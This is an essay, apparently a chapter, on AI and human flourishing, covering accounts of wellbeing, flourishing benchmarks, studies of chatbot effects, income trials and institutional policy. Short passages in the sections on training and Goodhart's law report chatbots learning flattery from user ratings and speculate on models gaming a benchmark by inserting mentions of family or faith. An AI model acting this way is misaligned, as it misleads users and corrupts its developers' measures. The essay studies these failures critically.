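Suppose a couple with a baby and a nine-year-old can lease a household machine that feeds, comforts, teaches and disciplines children at least as well as they do. They would still spend an hour with the children each evening. Nobody has brought up a child this way. Klainerman expects cheap robots to give ordinary people help that only aristocrats used to have, which could leave them more time for family, though many aristocrats used that help to see less of their children.

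On the capability-based account, the children's future freedom matters most, because they can't yet choose for themselves. If the machine could raise them to be healthy, well-educated adults who could love people and argue with them, the parents could hand over nearly all of the child-rearing. The parents would gain freedom too, especially one who had been doing most of the work alone. The machine would have to make itself gradually less necessary, so that at eighteen the children could run a home and settle a quarrel without it. This verdict would be wrong if the children could do all that at thirty and still had good reason to wish their parents had raised them.

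The value-based account is much less help with the baby, who has no considered values for the machine to serve. The machine would also help form the values by which she later judged her upbringing, so her approval at twenty-five would prove little. The account is more useful for the parents. A father may care a lot about noticing when his child is frightened and not at all about who washes the clothes. On this account, the parents should go through the work task by task, keep what matters to them and give the machine the rest.

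They might easily choose wrongly, because what they care about often happens during tasks they don't care about. A boy may tell his father about a bully while they are drying the dishes, but never bring it up in a scheduled hour. The practice-based theorist would therefore keep shared meals, bedtimes and some of the chores, even if the machine would do them better. The machine could still take the laundry, the paperwork and most of the night watch. On this account, an hour an evening is too little. That would be wrong if families who lived that way knew and trusted one another as well as families who shared the daily routine.

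But some family traditions are cruel. If a father beats his son because his own father beat him, or keeps his daughter out of school because girls in his family have never gone, handing the children to the machine might be best for them. The capability-based account explains why more directly than the practice-based one.

| Account | What it secures | Evidence of success | What an AI should do | Typical failure |
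|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-based | Real options, whether or not people take them up | People can do the thing, without the AI where that matters, when they try | Widen people's options and keep them able to manage without it | Unused freedom |
| Value-based | A world that fits what people care about on reflection | People still approve after trying alternatives and learning what influenced them | Find out the reasons behind a request, and be honest about its own influence | Mistaken or manipulated values |
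| Practice-based | Shared activities worth mastering | Newcomers join, improve and eventually teach others | Coach, explain and do the chores, leaving the central work to people | Closed or harmful traditions |

### Combining the accounts

The accounts conflict less than these verdicts may suggest. On all three, an AI system should help students learn without doing their thinking for them, and a companion should leave room for other people. The accounts differ mainly in the failures we would notice using them. With the capability-based account, we would notice that the girl can't go to school but not that the man has nobody who needs him, and with the practice-based account we would notice the reverse.

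So it makes sense to combine the three accounts. Capabilities would set a minimum for everyone of health, safety, education, enough money and a fair chance to take part. Practices would supply things worth doing with that freedom, and people's own values would guide their choice among them. Each part makes up for a weakness in another. Practices help people find out what they value, but someone who has discovered both music and farming still needs her values to decide which to give her life to. The minimum makes these choices available to more than a lucky few, and it rules out practices that deprive other people of their basic freedoms.

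This works well as long as people choose something demanding. Suppose a woman of fifty, who has played the cello in her town's orchestra for thirty years, gives it up. Over the next few years she also drops her evening classes, stops cooking and lets an AI system run her household. She watches television, goes for walks and chats with her neighbours. She has thought about it carefully and says she has had enough of being corrected. She still has all her freedoms and lives by her own values, but her life has lost the content that practices were supposed to supply.

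If her choice always takes priority, practices are only suggestions, and the combined view is little more than a capability-based account with better advice. If practices take priority, the AI system should keep steering her back towards the cello against her considered judgement, which is paternalism. A friend can believe she has given up something valuable and leave her alone, but the AI system that runs her household has to decide whether to tell her when it learns that the orchestra is short of a cellist.

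A reasonable rule is that an adult's considered choice takes priority over practices, but not over the floor. She may stop playing, but she may not keep her ten-year-old from learning anything at all. She also shouldn't be able to give an AI system permanent control over her money, her friendships and what she reads, because she would lose the power to change her mind. Mill made a similar exception for people who want to sell themselves into slavery. Under this rule, the AI system would tell her about the vacancy once and mention the orchestra again only if she said she was bored.

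Under this rule, a choice she could easily have reversed can become permanent without her deciding that it should. At fifty she could probably get her playing back within a year, but at seventy her hands may be too stiff. A defender of practices will say that the AI system should have pushed harder while there was time. If most people in her position later regretted stopping, that would be a good reason to change the rule. Until we know that, she can judge better than anyone else what thirty years of orchestral playing were worth to her.

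Her experience also makes her case an easy one. An eight-year-old girl who has never held a cello has no such experience, and she depends on other people to keep the orchestra going. It can lose one cellist, but if most of the players leave, it will close and she will have nobody to learn from. Each player is entitled to stop, but together they would take an option away from a child who had no say. The same could happen to mathematics if the people Gowers worries about stay away. An AI system that advises one person at a time can't prevent this, because no single player's decision closes the orchestra. To keep it open, someone has to pay for the hall and the teachers in the years when too few people want to play.

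## Training and testing AI for flourishing

The AI system that runs the cellist's household may talk to her every day, and its developer has to decide what to train it to do for her. In May 2026, Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed a research programme to guide such decisions. Developers have tried only parts of it, and most existing tests measure what chatbots say, which is much easier to observe than what happens to the people who use them.

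### Avoiding the bad and aiming at the good

The programme starts from the mathematical idea of an attractor, a state towards which a changing system tends to move, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Laukkonen and colleagues picture a chatbot's possible behaviours as a landscape in which some hollows are failures, such as flattery, manipulation or confidently making things up. Safety training builds hills around those hollows. A chatbot that rolls off the hills can settle anywhere on the plain beyond them, where its behaviour is "not-unsafe" but may do nobody much good. The researchers want developers to dig hollows in the plain too, so that the chatbot settles into behaviour that helps people.

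Proponents hope that training AI for flourishing will also make chatbots safer. Developers now tend to deal with failures one at a time, sometimes after the harm has happened, and they can't write a prohibition for a situation nobody foresaw. A chatbot that aimed to help its user understand things might be less likely to flatter, and that aim would still apply in new situations.

They support this mainly by analogy with psychology, where some methods designed to build well-being have also reduced psychiatric symptoms. Nobody has shown that the landscape has this shape. A chatbot trained to be supportive could just as easily become more flattering. Researchers could test the idea by training one copy of a model on prohibitions and another on positive aims, then comparing them in situations that neither encountered in training.

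Harm prevention also has clearer tests of success. Developers can count how often a model refuses harmful requests, but they have no similar count of good conversations. Laukkonen and colleagues report that the refusal rate has risen from almost zero in early models to more than 97%.

### What developers have tried

The proposals cover every stage of building a model, and developers have got much further with some than with others.

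| Stage | Proposal | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Add text that shows good character and many cultures' ethical traditions, and write examples where few exist | Developers routinely remove harmful text, but filters that can tell moral depth from politeness are still an idea |
| Training on feedback | Score traits such as honesty separately, teach written principles, and train on relationships that last months or years | Developers use separate scores and written principles, but the long-term training data is mostly a proposal |
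| Memory | Track a user's goals, and give lasting projects more weight than passing impulses | Chatbots can remember users, but ranking their desires in this way is mostly a proposal |
| Evaluation | Test a model's moral reasoning, and follow users to see whether they grow | Tests of answers exist, but long studies of users are rare |

The best-developed work concerns written principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 people to help draft principles for a chatbot. A model trained on these principles showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec that they disagreed with, though it rejected some requests. These projects show that developers can use public opinion to shape a model's behaviour, but not that doing so improved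 anyone's life.

An assistant could change people's lives more if it remembered their goals. Suppose a man tells his assistant in January that he wants to learn Portuguese so that he can talk to his wife's parents. One evening in March he is tired and asks it to translate a message from them. An assistant with no memory would just translate it, but one that remembers his goal might offer to help him read the message first. He may find that offer thoughtful or infuriating.

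For evaluation, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest counting cases of "scaffolded success", in which the assistant helps a user finish a task while building the user's skill to do it alone later. They also suggest asking users whether they feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others, since the answers might predict how people fare in the long run. Testing whether they do would require following people for years.

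### How the Flourishing AI Benchmark works

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for Gloo, a technology company that works with churches and other religious groups. This standard set of questions for comparing models covers the six domains in VanderWeele's measure of flourishing and adds a seventh, faith and spirituality. VanderWeele had treated religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not as one of its main components.

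The first version had 1,229 questions. Roughly 70% had a fixed right answer, and the rest asked for advice, such as how to save for retirement. The designers mostly reused existing questions. A model earned points for health by answering questions on anatomy, and for meaning by answering questions on academic philosophy.

Other language models judged this advice while playing the role of experts, such as a financial professional. They answered 25 yes-or-no questions, including whether a person could act on the advice. Harmful advice lost so many points that its score fell to zero. Judges for the other dimensions could also score an answer they considered relevant, so advice about retirement savings that recommended talking to one's family could earn a score for relationships too.

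Each dimension therefore has three scores: one for factual questions, one for advice on that subject and one for relevant advice given elsewhere. The benchmark combines them with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. It then combines the seven dimensions in the same way:

G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₇)^(1/7)

A low score pulls this figure down further than it would pull down an ordinary average.

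| A model's scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 80 on all seven | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 80 on six, 40 on one | 74.3 | 72.5 |
| 80 on six, 20 on one | 71.4 | 65.6 |
| 80 on six, 0 on one | 68.6 | 0 |
| 100 on six, 20 on one | 88.6 | 79.5 |

For the model with one score of 20, raising that score to 40 helps about as much as raising all six others from 80 to 90. The rule therefore gives developers a strong reason to work on the weakest dimension. But Hilliard and colleagues go too far when they say that strength in one area can't mask weakness in another. As the last row shows, a model could be terrible on relationships and still get an overall score of nearly 80.

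### What the scores show

In July 2025 the 28 models scored between 44 and 72, against a target of 90 that Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's o3 came first, with 43 for faith and between 66 and 88 on the other six dimensions. Without the faith dimension it would have scored 78, so adding that dimension lowered its score by six points.

The results also give a reason to doubt the judges. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, answered only 23% of the factual health questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve with four options. The judges still gave its health advice 88 out of 100, only slightly less than the 92 they gave o3, which had answered 78% of the factual questions correctly. A high score therefore doesn't show a patient that the advice is sound, because either the advice questions needed little medical knowledge or the judges were rewarding a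 caring and practical tone.

Gloo later cut the test to 807 questions and made more than half of them open-ended. In December 2025 o3 scored 84 on the new version, 12 points more than in July, but because the test had changed, the higher score doesn't show that the model had improved. xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 scored highest, at 85. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives new results from June for five models that were still available. Three had the same score as in December, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen 3 235B had each fallen from 83 to 79.

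### The same test with a Christian account of the good

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) kept the questions and the scoring method but gave the judges Christian criteria. The average score of 20 models fell from 78 to 61. Scores for faith fell from 79 to 48, but those for health fell only from 80 to 75, because Christian and secular advice about health largely agree.

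One question comes from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical chatbot answer recommends journaling, therapy and time, and says that letting go of resentment often helps the person who forgives. This answer does well under the general criteria but badly under the Christian criteria, because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping rather than a moral obligation. The better answer under the Christian criteria cites the Letter to the Ephesians and suggests prayer and perhaps talking to a pastor.

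The models also rank differently on the two tests. Grok 4, joint first on the general test, scored 63 on the Christian one, while Qwen 3 235B came first with 70. A company looking for the best model for flourishing would therefore choose a different one depending on whose account of flourishing it accepted. In June 2026 Gloo tested 36 models on the Christian version, and none scored above 78.

Skytland and colleagues conclude that these systems aren't neutral, because they default to an outlook that prioritizes individual choice and emotional comfort. The forgiveness example supports this conclusion, since advice to forgive for one's own sake assumes a view of what forgiveness is for. But the lower scores are less worrying than they look, because the person asking hadn't mentioned being a Christian, and the higher-scoring answer would have served a Muslim or an atheist poorly. Skytland and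 colleagues also accept that models can give explicitly Christian answers when users ask for them.

A capability-based version of the judge might reward an answer that laid out the person's options, while a practice-based version might favor one that helped her become a better friend. Each would rank the same answers differently.

### What happens to users

Both versions of the benchmark score a model's answers, not what happens to people afterwards, so a model can do well without improving anyone's life. For example, if a chatbot tells two lonely people to call their sisters, its answer gets the same score for the one who calls and for the one who enjoys the conversation so much that she stays up talking to the chatbot.

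Studies suggest that chatbots' short-term and long-term effects on loneliness may differ. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of text or voice conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) points out that the trial also had no group without a chatbot.

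Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave people chatbots for three weeks, some more flattering than others. People with the more flattering ones became less satisfied with their face-to-face contacts and were more likely to go back to the chatbot. This is evidence that a chatbot's design can affect people's relationships, though a three-week experiment can't show how long the effect lasts.

Loneliness is also too narrow a measure. Ruan and colleagues note that someone may feel no lonelier than before but spend less time with the people she loves, or have fewer people to call when she is ill. They want trials that measure these things and compare people who use AI with people who don't.

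The evidence on skill is stronger. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on an exam they later took alone. Students whose AI tutor gave hints and withheld the answers did 127% better in practice and about as well as the students without AI in the exam. The hints prevented the harm but led to no clear gain in what students could do unaided.

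Adults can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, a fairly large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Some who asked the assistant for explanations did well.

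Experienced people may also lose skill when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

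Autonomy is harder to study. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used AI to sort about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs or make value judgements for them. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which could still affect many people. They couldn't observe what users did next. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm, so training on those ratings could make the problem worse.

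### When the measure becomes the target

A measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Users' ratings are a reasonable guide to a model's quality until a developer trains the model to get high ratings. The model then learns whatever raises them, including flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

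A measure of flourishing would be a better target than a thumbs-up, but it would have the same weakness. VanderWeele's survey asks people whether their relationships are as satisfying as they would want them to be. If a developer rewarded a chatbot whenever a user's answer improved, the chatbot could help a lonely woman make friends, which takes months and often fails, or persuade her to expect less from friendship. Either would raise her score, but lowering her expectations would be quicker. Her answer would then be as poor a guide to her life as the Bengali widows' reports were to their health.

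Measuring seven dimensions instead of one makes cheating harder, but a model can still find shortcuts to a high score on each dimension. A model trained on the Flourishing AI Benchmark could learn to mention family in its financial advice and to recommend a therapist whatever the question. Because the benchmark combines scores with a geometric mean, raising the lowest score improves the total most, so a model that scored lowest on faith might also add a few lines about faith to answers about tax.

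Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some measures out of training and using them only to check the result. The best checks are ones that a chatbot can't easily influence by talking, such as an exam taken without AI or asking a user's sister how the user is doing. VanderWeele and Teubner support flourishing benchmarks while accepting that the benchmarks will always be imperfect. This is reasonable if developers use the scores to detect problems and don't train models to maximise them.

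### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues want companies and governments to judge AI by the flourishing it produces for what it costs. Their measure, Return on Flourishing, is

RoF = ΔF / C

where ΔF is the change in flourishing and C is the resources invested. F is a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They would supplement surveys with records such as sick leave and divorce rates, because surveys are too slow and expensive for companies that adopt AI quickly.

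Such records are easy to misread. Divorce may become rarer because marriages are happier or because people can't afford to leave. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in sick leave and ask people to interpret the figures in context.

The ratio has a different problem. Suppose one scheme raises workers' flourishing by 2 points for $10 per worker, and another raises it by 10 points for $100 per worker. The first has twice the return, although the second raises flourishing five times as much. A company that maximised RoF would choose the cheap scheme even if it could easily afford the better one.

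Adding up the dimensions also lets a gain in one make up for a loss in another. If all six have equal weight, a gain of 12 points in financial well-being outweighs a loss of 10 in relationships. Ruan and colleagues try to prevent this with five conditions that should be met before a company expands its use of an AI system. The overall return should be positive compared with what would have happened otherwise, no important dimension should fall below an agreed threshold, and no affected group should suffer an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold under other reasonable measures and weights, and no feasible alternative should do better.

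They illustrate the conditions with an imaginary company that introduces AI into 2,000 jobs over twelve months, one unit at a time, so that later units provide a comparison. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers have less autonomy, security and sense of meaning. This would count as a success in an ordinary business review. Under the five conditions, the company would have to redesign the work, perhaps by guaranteeing retraining and sharing the gains.

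These conditions would stop a company from trading its workers' autonomy for output, but would do less to stop it from gaming the figures. If the unhappiest workers left or lost their jobs, the average among those who stayed would rise, so the company would have to keep surveying people after they left. Workers might also give cheerful answers if they thought they would lose their jobs over a bad result. The proposal calls for confidentiality and for thresholds that the company doesn't set alone, but nobody has tried it in a real company.

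The most serious problem is a conflict within the proposal itself. At one point Ruan and colleagues put flourishing directly into an AI system's objective:

R = αΠ + βF

In the formula αΠ + βF, Π is profit, engagement or output, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights, with β approaching 1 as AI makes society richer. With both weights at one half, a system could raise profit by 20 points, lower flourishing by 10 and still increase its total score by 5. If F has nearly all the weight, the system has a strong incentive to find shortcuts that raise the measure of flourishing without improving people's lives, as Goodhart's law predicts. The paper later argues that RoF should help people make decisions and should not be a single number for an AI system to maximise. This later position is right, because people who use RoF to review a system can notice that a figure has become misleading, whereas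 a system that maximises it has an incentive to make it misleading.

### Guidance that a user has authorised

Even a perfect measure of flourishing wouldn't give a developer the right to make people flourish. Laukkonen and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by distinguishing guidance that a user has authorised from goals that someone else sets for the user. They compare authorised guidance to hiring a doctor or lawyer, where the client wants more than obedience but still makes the final decision.

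The distinction between serving a person's own goals and choosing goals for her works well in clear cases. Suppose a woman who is trying to stop gambling tells her assistant to block betting sites and to refuse if she asks it to unblock them. If she asks one night and it refuses, it is overruling what she wants at that moment for the sake of a goal she set herself. She should still be able to cancel the arrangement, perhaps after a day's delay, or her earlier decision would bind her permanently. If the assistant also decided that she drank too much and stopped suggesting restaurants with a bar, it would be pursuing a goal she had never given it, even if drinking less would be good for her.

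It is harder to tell whether a user has authorised guidance when an assistant infers the user's goals from its memory. The man learning Portuguese said what he wanted in January, but he didn't ask anyone to hold him to it. The assistant could ask whether he wants to be reminded of his goal when he requests a translation. If he says yes, he has authorised the offer it makes in March, and if he says no, it should translate the message.

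A user's permission, like a change in her values, can also result from influence. Her permission would mean more if she could see what the assistant had recorded about her and if the company behind it had no commercial reason to want her agreement.

VanderWeele and Teubner think companies should stop developing most or all social and relational chatbots, because the long-term harm to people's relationships is likely to outweigh any temporary relief from loneliness. They cite one survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. The case is strong for teenagers, who are still learning how to have friends and can't fully consent to the risk. It is weaker for adults, because no long trial has yet compared people who use AI companions with people who don't, and some adults may have no better company available.

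Authorisation could also improve the rule that the AI system should tell the cellist about a vacancy only once. On the day she stopped playing, the system could instead ask whether she would like to be told about the orchestra a year later.

But many people never answer such questions or change a setting, so the default determines whether the assistant reminds them, flatters them or leaves them alone. At present, the company that sells the assistant usually sets that default. Laukkonen and colleagues admit that no choice of aims is neutral, and they leave open when a system may resist what a user says she wants.

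## What institutions can provide

Institutions are lasting bodies or systems of rules, such as states, markets, schools and firms, that distribute resources and set incentives. For example, a company chooses its AI assistant's default settings, a government can restrict that choice, and a town can pay for its orchestra's rehearsal hall. In a society that no longer needed everyone to work, institutions could provide income, for which the evidence is strongest, as well as free time, education, roles for people and a say in how AI is used.

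### Income without work

People who no longer earn wages need money from somewhere else. One option is a guaranteed income, a regular payment that people get whether or not they work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed American trial, organised by the research group OpenResearch. From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 randomly assigned people in Texas and Illinois and $50 a month to another 2,000. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes. Their households had made about $29,900 on average in 2019, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

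On average, recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group and earned about $1,800 a year less, not counting the payments. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Participants used a phone app to record how they spent their time on two days each month. Leisure increased most, while time spent on childcare, exercise and self-improvement hardly changed. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but the trial found no clear increase in the number who did. Eva Vivalt told CBS News that researchers had expected people to hold out for better jobs, but the quality of their jobs didn't improve.

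Recipients reported higher well-being in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller et al., 2024), a study of the same people, found the same pattern for stress and mental health, and no improvement in physical health. According to CBS News, recipients spent more on health care and had 26% more hospital stays. They may have been getting treatment they had put off, though it didn't make them measurably healthier within three years. After the payments ended, recipients still seemed less likely to be working, but the gap had narrowed and could have been due to chance.

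Vivalt argues that the money necessarily improved recipients' well-being because it gave them more choice. A capability-based theorist would agree that it gave them more freedom. But recipients' own reports suggest that this freedom didn't keep making them feel better, which is a reason not to equate freedom with well-being. OpenResearch acknowledges that cash can't fix chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing. University of Chicago Urban Labs' *ORUS Initial Findings* (2024) adds that the first papers don't cover benefits to children or other household members.

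In a trial in 2017 and 2018, Finland's social insurance agency paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found a job. The payment roughly matched the basic unemployment benefit it replaced, so the main change was that the money came without conditions. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, but the government changed the benefit rules for other unemployed people that year, so the cause is uncertain. The trial measured days in work and didn't collect time diaries.

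In a telephone survey near the end of Finland's basic income experiment, recipients rated their lives 7.3 out of 10 on average, versus 6.8 in the comparison group, and reported better mental health. Only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group responded, so the difference may partly reflect who chose to answer. Nobody knows whether the difference lasted after the payments stopped.

Smaller American trials show more favourable results for employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 pilots. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment, but its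 evidence includes firsthand reports and studies without random assignment. Comparison groups matter because employment can rise for other reasons. In the OpenResearch trial, the share of recipients in work rose from 58% to 72%, but OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that it rose from 59% to 74% in the comparison group.

These trials suggest that most people with a modest guaranteed income will keep working when jobs are available. Like the studies of lottery winners, they can't show what a society without work would be like, because prices and clubs would also change if a whole country stopped working. The American recipients also knew that their payments would end after three years, so giving up a career would have been risky.

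A trial in Kenya comes closer in one respect, because the charity GiveDirectly is paying every adult in 44 villages for twelve years. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Basic Income* that after about two years people weren't working less overall, though many had moved from wage labour to working for themselves. But those villagers were very poor and still had plenty of useful work to do.

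### Wealth and meaning

A very rich society could afford much larger payments. People in richer countries are generally more satisfied with their lives, and *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) found no level of income at which satisfaction stopped rising. But *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) used a Gallup survey of about 140,000 people in 132 countries and found that people in poorer countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion seemed to explain part of the difference.

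The Global Flourishing Study uses more detailed questions but covers fewer places. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) reported its first results, from about 203,000 people in 22 countries and territories, most of whom Gallup surveyed in 2023. Indonesia had the highest average score for flourishing and Japan the lowest. Richer countries tended to do better on financial security and on how people rated their lives overall, but many did worse on meaning and relationships. Laukkonen and colleagues note that social connection and childhood experiences were important across countries.

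None of this shows that becoming rich makes people's lives less meaningful. Rich and poor countries also differ in religion, family size and history, and people in different cultures may use a ten-point scale differently. Twenty-two countries are too few to separate these influences. A pattern among countries also may not hold among individuals. Ward and King's *Poor but Happy?* (2016) found that Americans with higher incomes tended to report more meaning, especially if they weren't feeling happy. The flourishing study surveys the same people every year, so its later waves can show what changed first in a person's life, but not what would happen if Indonesia became as rich as Japan.

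We can conclude only that wealth doesn't reliably bring meaning. A government that made everyone rich would have reason to check whether people still belonged to a community, because the religious communities that seem to help in poorer countries don't automatically grow with the economy.

### Free time

People can't always use money to buy free time, because many employers offer only full-time jobs. At the start of the OpenResearch trial, 44% of participants with jobs wanted to work more or fewer hours than they did. Almost all of the later fall in work came from people not having a job, rather than from people working shorter weeks. A government that wanted people to have both work and free time would probably have to change the rules about working hours as well as give people money.

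*Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 2,900 workers at 141 organisations that cut hours without cutting pay. After six months, workers reported less burnout and better health than before, while workers at 12 companies that hadn't changed their hours reported no similar improvement. The organisations had volunteered, so they may have been unusually well run, and the workers knew what everyone hoped to find, which may have influenced their answers.

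The timing of free time matters as well. Young and Lim (2014), in *Time as a Network Good*, used surveys of more than 500,000 Americans and found that unemployed people, like workers, felt better at weekends. Weekends don't give unemployed people more time off, but they do free their friends and families from work. This is good evidence for shared days off, which no one can arrange alone. A state might still want to keep the weekend even if machines did most of the work.

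### Education for a life not organised around jobs

Most governments justify schools largely by the jobs that pupils will get. Teaching the capacities that Yao wants people to keep, such as giving reasons and challenging decisions, would give schools another purpose. Citizens need to know how to ask for reasons, professionals such as teachers and doctors need enough judgement to disagree with AI, and communities need places to argue about its goals. All of them need regular practice, because each task that people hand over to AI takes away a chance to learn.

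Schools can also introduce children to activities that might fill a life without a job. *Investigating the Causal Effects of Arts Education* (Bowen and Kisida, 2023) studied 42 schools in Houston, some of them chosen by lottery for extra arts teaching with local artists and museums. Pupils at those schools got into trouble less often, wrote better (by 0.13 standard deviations) and showed slightly more compassion for others. These gains are modest, and nobody yet knows whether the children will keep practising the arts into middle age.

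Adults need somewhere to learn too. Denmark's folk high schools, which began in 1844, offer adults residential courses in subjects such as music, crafts and politics, without exams or grades. They show that a state can support learning that leads to no qualification. Their students choose to attend, though, so other adults may not want the same thing.

### Protected roles and guaranteed jobs

Some people will want a job more than a payment or a course. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares how satisfying and meaningful people find 417 occupations with how exposed each is to automation. In estimates from 2013, the most exposed jobs were the ones people liked least. In estimates from 2023, which take account of language models, that pattern had weakened or reversed, and the exposed jobs included teachers, therapists and senior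 executives. Exposure means only that AI could do some of a job's tasks, but companies can no longer be relied on to automate the dull jobs first.

Governments can reserve roles for people by law. In 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy, although licensed therapists may still use AI for paperwork. Such a law protects therapists, and patients whom AI might harm, but it doesn't help someone who can't afford a human therapist. Reserving a role for people is easier to defend where being human is part of the service, as it arguably is with a judge.

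A job guarantee is a promise by the state to employ anyone who wants to work. O'Neill and colleagues prefer it to a basic income, which they fear would create a "meaning vacuum". They suggest funding the jobs with the wealth AI creates and choosing work that markets undervalue, such as restoring the environment or supporting people with mental illness.

The best small test took place in Marienthal, the Austrian village where Jahoda and her colleagues had studied unemployment ninety years earlier. From 2020 the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least a year. Kasy and Lehner (2023), in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly assigned 62 people to start immediately or a few months later. Those who started first had more money and security, more structure to their days, more company and a stronger sense of being valued, but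 their physical health didn't improve. Structure, company and feeling valued are close to what Jahoda thought people get from work besides pay.

The trial was tiny, and the comparison lasted only until the second group started. But it supports O'Neill and colleagues' view that a job can give people something a payment doesn't, at least while others have jobs. It doesn't show that governments must choose between jobs and payments. O'Neill and colleagues list both among their policies, and a secure income could let someone turn down a bad guaranteed job.

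### A say in how AI is used

Yao argues that a right to refuse an AI system isn't real if refusing leads to delay, suspicion or worse service. A hospital that let patients ask for a human doctor but made them wait six months would fail this test. So would an appeal to an official who had no power to change the system's decision.

The most familiar way to give workers a say is to put them on company boards, as German law requires at large firms. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviews the evidence from Europe and finds zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. One reason may be that workers usually have too few seats to win a vote. If so, giving people a say in AI will change little unless they can also block decisions.

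Three groups of researchers have proposed larger changes to how markets and governments work. Edelman and colleagues would change what companies get paid for and use AI to speed up democratic regulation. Laukkonen and colleagues would spread decisions about AI across many bodies. O'Neill and colleagues draw on post-growth economics, whose supporters want rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth.

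| Proposal | Who would run it | What they would need to know | Whether anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying AI companies for good outcomes | Organisations that bargain for thousands of customers | What each customer values, and how much the product helped | Some AI companies promote payment by business results, but payment by flourishing is still an idea |
| Higher taxes on activity that doesn't benefit people | Governments | Which purchases serve people's values | Only for particular harms, as with tobacco taxes |
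| AI delegates for faster regulation | Governments and regulators | The values of everyone affected | Not in government |
| Many centres of oversight | Communities, charities, companies and licensed private regulators | Local values, and how AI behaves in use | In pieces, such as the chatbot principles that members of the public helped draft |
| Post-growth limits | Governments, citizens' assemblies and cooperatives | How much AI consumes, and whether everyone has enough | Resource limits are common, but few apply to AI |

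### Markets that pay for good outcomes

A company that charges a monthly subscription earns the same from a customer who learns Portuguese as from one who doesn't. Edelman and colleagues suggest that customers could join an intermediary that would find out what each of them valued, bargain with suppliers on their behalf and pay according to how much a product had helped. An intermediary for language learners might pay the supplier of an AI tutor very little until the learners could hold a conversation. It could afford tests that no single customer would pay for, and suppliers would find it harder to ignore thousands of customers than one.

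*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) explains how the way customers pay for AI affects incentives. If they pay for each word, the system has an incentive to be wordy. If they pay a flat subscription, the company can save money by lowering quality. Paying for results avoids both problems, but someone has to judge the results, and the judge is often another AI system that makes mistakes and costs money to run. One answer is to use a cheap sign, such as the length of the work, to decide whether a full check is worthwhile.

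That may work for a report, but an easily checked sign of friendship is harder to find. An intermediary would also have to work out what would have happened anyway, since a tutor could otherwise earn more by recruiting eager pupils than by teaching well. A companion app might make its users happier while their friends saw less of them. Edelman and colleagues recognise that intermediaries would have to price such effects on other people, but they don't yet know how.

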